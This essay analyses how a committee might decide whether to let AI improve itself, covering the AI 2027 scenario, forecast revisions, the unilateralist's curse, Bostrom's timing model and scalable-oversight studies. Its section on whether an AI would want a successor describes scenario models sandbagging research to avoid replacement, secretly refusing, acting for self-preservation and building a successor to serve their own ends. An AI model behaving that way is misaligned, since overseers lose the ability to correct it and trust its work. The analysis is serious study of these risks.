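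AI 2027 assumes that the vote belongs to people with their own reasons to continue. Company leaders stand to gain money and power if work continues, and the officials want to beat China. Nobody on the committee represents people who would share the danger but not those gains. The slowdown ending makes this worse in one respect, because the enlarged committee controls the most powerful AI in the world. It has between five and ten technology executives and a similar number of officials, including the President. Its members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes secret plots harder. But when a presidential candidate proposes giving Congress control, the Vice President answers that Congress is too slow.

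### How the forecast has changed

The authors called 2027 the most likely single year for their milestones, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a company's coding, for example, was 2030. They have revised their forecasts several times since.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The median for a superhuman coder moved back by a year and a half |
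| February 2026 | Measured progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts moved only slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave the February figure in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and later raised it to about 75%. The April revision is in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August one is in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

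In November the forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had progressed about 1.7 times as fast, putting research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If that lead held, something like Agent-4 would arrive around April 2027 and the committee would meet in May.

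The new forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. When Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI's research judgement would keep improving at its recent rate, they projected a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

But in August even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate, which had a wide margin of error, was too high. Measured progress was also behind the story in July, yet AI's effect on research was ahead of it in November. Research may have sped up before the results reached the benchmarks, but an error in the 1.7 estimate would produce the same mismatch.

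### The unilateralist's curse

OpenBrain's committee at least makes one decision for the whole company. When several companies could each start the process, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in their 2016 paper "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity". In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing this would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

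Suppose five teams could each let an AI begin improving itself, and that doing so would be disastrous. Each team has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and starting. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one starts is 41%. With ten teams, that chance rises to 65%. No team has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three remedies. The simplest is for the teams to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. If they can't, each team can allow for the curse in its own judgement, much as a sensible bidder at an auction remembers that the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize most. Or a team can defer to the group, acting only if the group would vote for it or a recognised authority would approve it. Under their "principle of conformity", people should become less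 willing to act alone when others could also act and have chosen not to.

The second remedy can reverse a team's judgment. Suppose the teams start out thinking that safety and disaster are equally likely, and that each also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe start dangerous. A team that judges it safe can be 90% confident on its own evidence. If the other four all judged it dangerous, the chance that it is safe drops to about 0.14%. The team should allow for this possibility even if nobody tells it what the others think, because its decision to start matters most when all the others have held back. In a real race, however, rivals may have held back only because they don't yet have a good enough AI. A company would have to know why they held back, and rivals keep that kind of information secret.

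The curse also applies in reverse when any team can block the others, because one mistaken objection is enough to stop something safe and valuable. The table shows both risks for five teams that are each wrong 10% of the time in either direction.

| Teams that must judge it safe | Chance that a dangerous start goes ahead | Chance that a safe start is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |
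| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority produces the fewest mistakes overall, but approving a dangerous start is worse than blocking a safe one because it may be impossible to undo. If the teams block a safe start, they lose time but can vote again when they have better evidence. This is a reason to require four votes, or even all five if objections expire after a while. Giving every member a permanent veto would be a poor rule, because each new member would make approval harder, and a member could use the veto to extract concessions or hold back a competitor.

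These figures assume that the teams make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they will be wrong together, and a dangerous start will go ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table. Shared interests are worse. If the prospect of money and power raises each member's chance of wrongly approving to 60%, a majority of five will approve 68% of the time. Voting cancels out random errors but strengthens a common bias, so adding more executives to OpenBrain's committee would not have helped.

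A different default might have changed the outcome in the bad ending of AI 2027, where OpenBrain's committee voted 6–4 to continue. If the rules had required seven votes to continue, the same votes would have stopped Agent-4. But four members could then also have held up a harmless model while DeepCent caught up.

The whistleblower is an awkward case for the principle of conformity. Many people at OpenBrain presumably knew about the memo, and the more people who can leak a secret, the more likely someone is to leak it unwisely. Yet in the story, the leak forces the company to answer to outsiders. "The Unilateralist's Curse" is about people who all want the common good. When a group has a strong interest in keeping a secret, the fact that its members keep it is much weaker evidence that they should.

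### Practising the decision

Nobody knows how often real executives and officials would make these mistakes, but somebody could find out before the decision is urgent. In May, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for its Anthropic Institute, which Jack Clark leads. The agenda includes the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. Axios reports that this would be a tabletop exercise to find out how company leaders, their boards and governments really make decisions. In such an exercise, people play the roles they would have in a crisis and respond as an organiser reveals new events. Clark also suggested that rival countries may need a way to talk to one another in an emergency, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

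The agenda raised the drill as a question to work on and reported no results. The nearest thing to a result is the set of roughly 25 exercises behind *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* reports that running these exercises required saying concretely how an AI or a government might act. But it doesn't say how many groups chose to stop, which is the number a company writing a rule would most want to know.

A drill could supply that number if the organisers designed it as an experiment. They could write one file of ambiguous evidence, like the noise results and probe readings on Agent-4, and give it to several groups that cannot talk to one another. The AI would be dangerous in half of the drills and safe in the other half, and the players would not know which. The organisers could then roughly estimate both kinds of error in the table and see whether groups tend to make the same mistakes. If the AI were always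 dangerous, players would soon learn to stop every time, and the drills would not show how they might act when a false alarm was possible.

The people who would actually decide should take part in the drill, since a junior employee playing the chief executive has no shares at stake. Even then, players may be more cautious than they would be in a real decision, because they know no rival will overtake them while they think. Axios notes that the Institute also helps Anthropic's reputation as the responsible laboratory. An outside body should therefore run the drill and publish the result, since a company would find it hard to announce that its own board had failed.

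### Whether the AI would want a successor

So far only people have had a say, but by the time of the vote an AI may be doing most of the work and giving its managers advice. Its interests could affect whether self-improvement happens. People usually assume it would want to improve. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that being smarter makes almost any goal easier to achieve, so AIs that can improve themselves probably will.

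Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Lawfare, 2024; first version posted in 2023) that the incentives are more complicated than the classic accounts assume. People fear a more capable AI because it might have different goals and be strong enough to impose them. An AI that builds a successor more capable than itself has the same reason for fear. Salib adds that editing itself wouldn't remove the danger, because if its goals changed along the way, the new version would want to keep the new ones.

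The argument depends on the order in which abilities appear. On the Lawfare podcast, Salib said he expects less danger than in the standard story if AIs can understand the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves. If the order is reversed, an AI may start improving itself without realising what it has to lose. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own tools in 2025 with no apparent concern for their future goals. That case is only a mild warning, because better tools don't change the model's weights, and an AI that understood the risk might accept such upgrades too.

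An AI would also have little to fear if it could make its successor share its goals. Salib accepts that it might do this by solving interpretability, which would let it read goals directly from a model's internal workings. Agent-4 at first behaves as Salib would predict, deliberately doing poor work on research that would replace it with something it can't control. It then learns enough about how models work to build Agent-5 to serve its own ends. Salib's argument could therefore be correct and still give people only as much time as an AI needs to solve alignment for itself.

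The AI must also care what its successor does, and be free to refuse. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, although the group as a whole acts to preserve itself. A real company could respond to an open refusal by retraining the model or by giving the job to an older, more obedient one. A reluctant AI at one company offers little protection if another company's AI is willing, so the unilateralist's curse would apply to AIs as well as to people.

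If a model warned that its successor would be dangerous, a committee should listen, because the model might know more about the successor than anyone in the room. But the committee shouldn't treat the model as a neutral witness. The model has a stake in stopping the work, since it would avoid being replaced, just as the executives have a stake in continuing it, since they would profit.

A secret refusal would be harder to deal with. If a model quietly did bad research to avoid being replaced, the company would see progress slow and might conclude that good ideas were running out. Estimates of the reproduction number would be too low, and could jump as soon as the model found a way to control its successor. The trick that first exposed Agent-4 might help. If adding noise to a model improves its research, the company should check whether the model had been doing bad work on purpose.

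## Calculating how long to wait

A committee that stops an AI from building its successor also has to decide how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the successor safer, but it postpones whatever good the successor would do, such as curing diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) built a mathematical model that weighs the two. For most of the assumptions he tried, the best wait was less than ten years, and often it was zero.

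### A simple illustration

The numbers in this example are only for illustration. Suppose that an AI started today would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything of value, and that safety work halves this risk every year. Each year of delay costs 1% of the value at stake. After a wait of t years, the expected loss, as a share of that value, is:

expected loss = 0.10 × 2⁻ᵗ + 0.01 × t

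The first year of waiting is a bargain, because it lowers the risk by five percentage points and costs only one. The fourth year lowers the risk by about 0.6 points and still costs one. The best moment to stop waiting comes in between, when a little more delay would cost exactly as much as it saved. A risk that halves every year is falling, at any moment, at a yearly rate of 0.69 times its current size (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). At the best moment, therefore:

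0.69 × 0.10 × 2⁻ᵗ = 0.01

This gives 2ᵗ = 6.9, so t is about 2.8 years. If the loss from each year of delay is 5% instead, 2ᵗ is only 1.39 and t is about half a year. Each row of the table after the first changes one input.

| Starting risk | Time for risk to halve | Cost of a year's delay | Best wait | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1% | 2.8 years | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1 year | 5% | 0.5 years | 7.2% |
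| 10% | 1 year | 0.1% | 6.1 years | 0.14% |
| 5% | 1 year | 1% | 1.8 years | 1.4% |
| 75% | 1 year | 1% | 5.7 years | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2 years | 1% | 3.6 years | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10 years | 1% | None | 10% |

Doubling the starting risk or halving the yearly loss from delay lengthens the best wait by a year. The loss from delay probably matters most, because people disagree about whose losses to count. Someone who counts only people now alive, who have an average of 40 years left to live, might put it at 2.5% a year. Someone who counts all future generations might put it at 0.1% or less, since a year is a tiny part of a future that could last for millions of years. That choice moves the best wait from 1.5 years to more than six. The starting risk matters almost as much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates of the danger from AI that range from 5% to 75%, a difference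 that moves the wait by about four years.

Slower safety work lengthens the wait up to a point, because the risk takes longer to fall to a tolerable level. But if the work is so slow that the risk takes more than about seven years to halve, even the first year of delay does more harm than good, and the calculation favours starting at once.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, and his basic model measures outcomes by their life expectancy. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

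Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. He has told critics that he does not mean a 97% risk is acceptable, because this first model leaves out too much.

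His next model lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage every year. The longest average life comes from launching when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The starting risk is not in the formula and affects only how long the risk takes to fall that far. The table gives some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

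| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right cell as well, but a reader who recoded the model found that this is a misprint for 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

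Even a long wait can leave a high risk at launch. When safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, the formula sets the launch at the point where the risk has fallen to 19%. People who began with a 50% risk would wait more than nine years and then accept nearly a one-in-five chance that everybody dies. They would stop waiting then because another year of safety work would lower the risk by less than two percentage points, while 2.5% of them would die of ordinary causes during that year.

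Bostrom's later versions of the model show how easily the best wait can change. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best wait is zero again. A committee could not use measurements to choose between these versions, because they differ in what people want.

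### Hurrying to the brink

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until a superintelligence is within reach, then pause briefly before putting it to full use. Before the pause, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. During the pause, they can test the real system and have it help with the safety work.

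Bostrom assumes that this would bring a burst of progress, with the risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years would roughly halve the risk. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of his assumed periods ends, so their lengths mostly reflect his guess about when the easy safety gains will run out.

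The same assumption is his reason for hurrying. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety work in the meantime would lower it by only 5% a year. If people could choose when to build the system, the best choice under the model would be to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years.

In a hard takeoff, people would have to recognise the point at which to pause, and then stop, just when AI was improving fastest. Gan models an 18-month takeoff using the AI Futures Project's estimates. In the last three months of that takeoff, AI makes half of its total progress and people face three quarters of the danger. A team that recognised that point three months late would have missed its chance to pause. The pause would also have to cover research inside the company, which Bostrom's model does not separate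 from the launch.

Bostrom also models tests that an AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety. Even with tests this weak, people do better if they decide as the results come in than if they fix a date beforehand. In one scenario testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2. These results count against Amodei's proposed waiting period to the extent that the period would end on a fixed date.

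Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, and he does not conclude that governments should impose one. A pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause later, drive the work into secret projects, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when it ends. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says current leads are only a few months, which is too short for most of the pauses he calculates.

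### The people Bostrom leaves out

Extinction would deprive future generations of their lives as well as killing everyone alive, but Bostrom left the loss of future generations for later work. This surprised many readers because his earlier papers helped found longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses him of giving himself deniability, since he can answer objections to his reckless conclusions by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom similarly told commenters that he would not defend this view as the whole truth but thinks it deserves some weight. Philosophers often work this way, and the paper's title does mention existing people, but the paper claims that surgery is the right comparison without saying that this depends on one moral view.

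To test how much the omission matters, one commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait would grow from eight months to eleven years. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%.

The same commenter also objected to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk be read as the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A 97% chance that everybody dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who wants humanity to continue should prefer it, because it leaves survivors who could have children. Another commenter pointed out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled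 everything on a slim chance of immortality.

Counting future generations does not always favour a long wait, however. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Delay lowers the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is large compared with other risks, and otherwise tends to raise it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, though that is still far below 19%.

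In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Almost anyone would refuse, and the driver ought to ask. For superintelligence, Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can study the trade-offs whoever makes the decision, just as a patient can. That is true, but his own results imply that old and sick people gain from an early launch while young and healthy people gain from a later one, so they would disagree, and the best date depends partly on whose interests are counted.

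Häggström dreads the paper's influence on policymakers, among whom he counts Amodei. Clark (2026), who works at Amodei's company, summarised the paper in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*).

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Some people refuse to trade extinction against benefits and set a limit on the risk instead. Fortune (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Once a limit is set, the wait depends only on the starting risk and the speed of safety work, and the losses from delay no longer affect it. In the illustration, where a 10% risk halves every year, reaching 1% would take 3.3 years, and reaching three in a million, a limit often quoted from the American programme to build the atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project, would take 15.

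In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a fission bomb might make the air so hot that its atomic nuclei would fuse, releasing more heat and causing more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who later that year let Fermi's reactor run in Chicago. But Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, as saying that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work.

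Bethe estimated that the bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure that ignition required. But according to Physics Today, nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out ignition when they tested the bomb in July 1945.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the full report, LA-602, a year after the test. They concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was likely at any temperature, because the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion. Any reaction would therefore die out, as it does in a reactor with a multiplication factor below 1. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their point that only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned, could reach the necessary temperature.

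The famous limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In the usual version, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. A Guardian article, reproduced in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

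Both numbers are doubtful. LA-602 compares energy gains with losses but gives no such odds, and the physicists had little basis for calculating them without measured fusion rates. The story also depends on what Compton told Buck, a novelist, some 17 years after the event. He may have misremembered, Buck may have misunderstood him, or he may have meant only that the chance was tiny.

Compton's attitude to the risk is better documented than his calculation of it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his remark that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Although the Allies could have lost the war if they had stopped work on the bomb, he did not think that justified a larger risk.

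### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in May 2025 that AI companies calculate a similar probability, the chance that people lose control of superintelligence, before they build it. He calls this the Compton constant. In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he says it is not enough for companies to "feel good about it". He wants several companies to use an agreed method and hopes their results will create political pressure for safety rules.

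Tegmark and three of his students had tried a calculation of their own in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They studied how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, and measured the difference in ability with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. They had language models of different strengths play four games that stand in for oversight, and worked out how each side's performance depended on its general ability.

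They then considered supervision as a chain. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. A laboratory could try to supervise recursive self-improvement in this way, with each generation checking its successor. For a total gap of 400 points, the researchers calculated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
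| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further when the supervised system is stronger. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark has calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity, which is close to the failure rates in the last two games.

These figures do not yet give a Compton constant. They describe one method of control in four games, and a real company could add other methods, such as examining the model's internal workings or refusing to run a model so far ahead of its overseer. But after a hard takeoff, the gap might be much larger than 400 points. The failure rate also ranges from 48% to 91% across the games, and there is no theory for deciding which game resembles the real problem. The Los Alamos physicists could make assumptions about the bomb that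 favored ignition and still find that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. AI researchers have no comparable law that would let them calculate a worst case instead of guessing.

### How much safety a month of research buys

How fast safety work reduces the risk may be the hardest input to find, because nobody has measured it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how much a regulator would need to know about it. In his model, the regulator promises to always keep the danger below a ceiling and to delay each advance by no more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival does not catch up.

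Under the AI Futures Project's estimates, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody had done any safety research. Bringing it down to the ceiling would take 5.8 halvings of the danger. A company that devoted all its chips to safety would need 2.9 months per halving, or about 17 months in total. That fits within the 30 months available (18 months of unrestricted takeoff plus 12 months of permitted delay). But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

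Gan also describes a plan that works if the research is at least 69% as productive. The company spends the first year entirely on safety. By then its supply of chips has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of them instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The risk of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the AI Futures Project's estimate. Customers get no service under this plan for two and a half years.

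This plan pauses before AI capabilities rise, whereas Bostrom would pause when they are near their peak. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive, but a late pause cannot remove the risks people have already faced by then. Which plan is better depends on how much more researchers learn about safety from an advanced system than from today's models, and Bostrom's figures for that are also assumptions.

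Gan's productivity figure is a guess based on other guesses. The AI Futures Project had suggested that strict rules could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause and calculated that research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger every month to achieve that reduction. A company with a more hopeful figure would calculate a shorter wait, so if each company relied on its own calculation, the most hopeful would start first.
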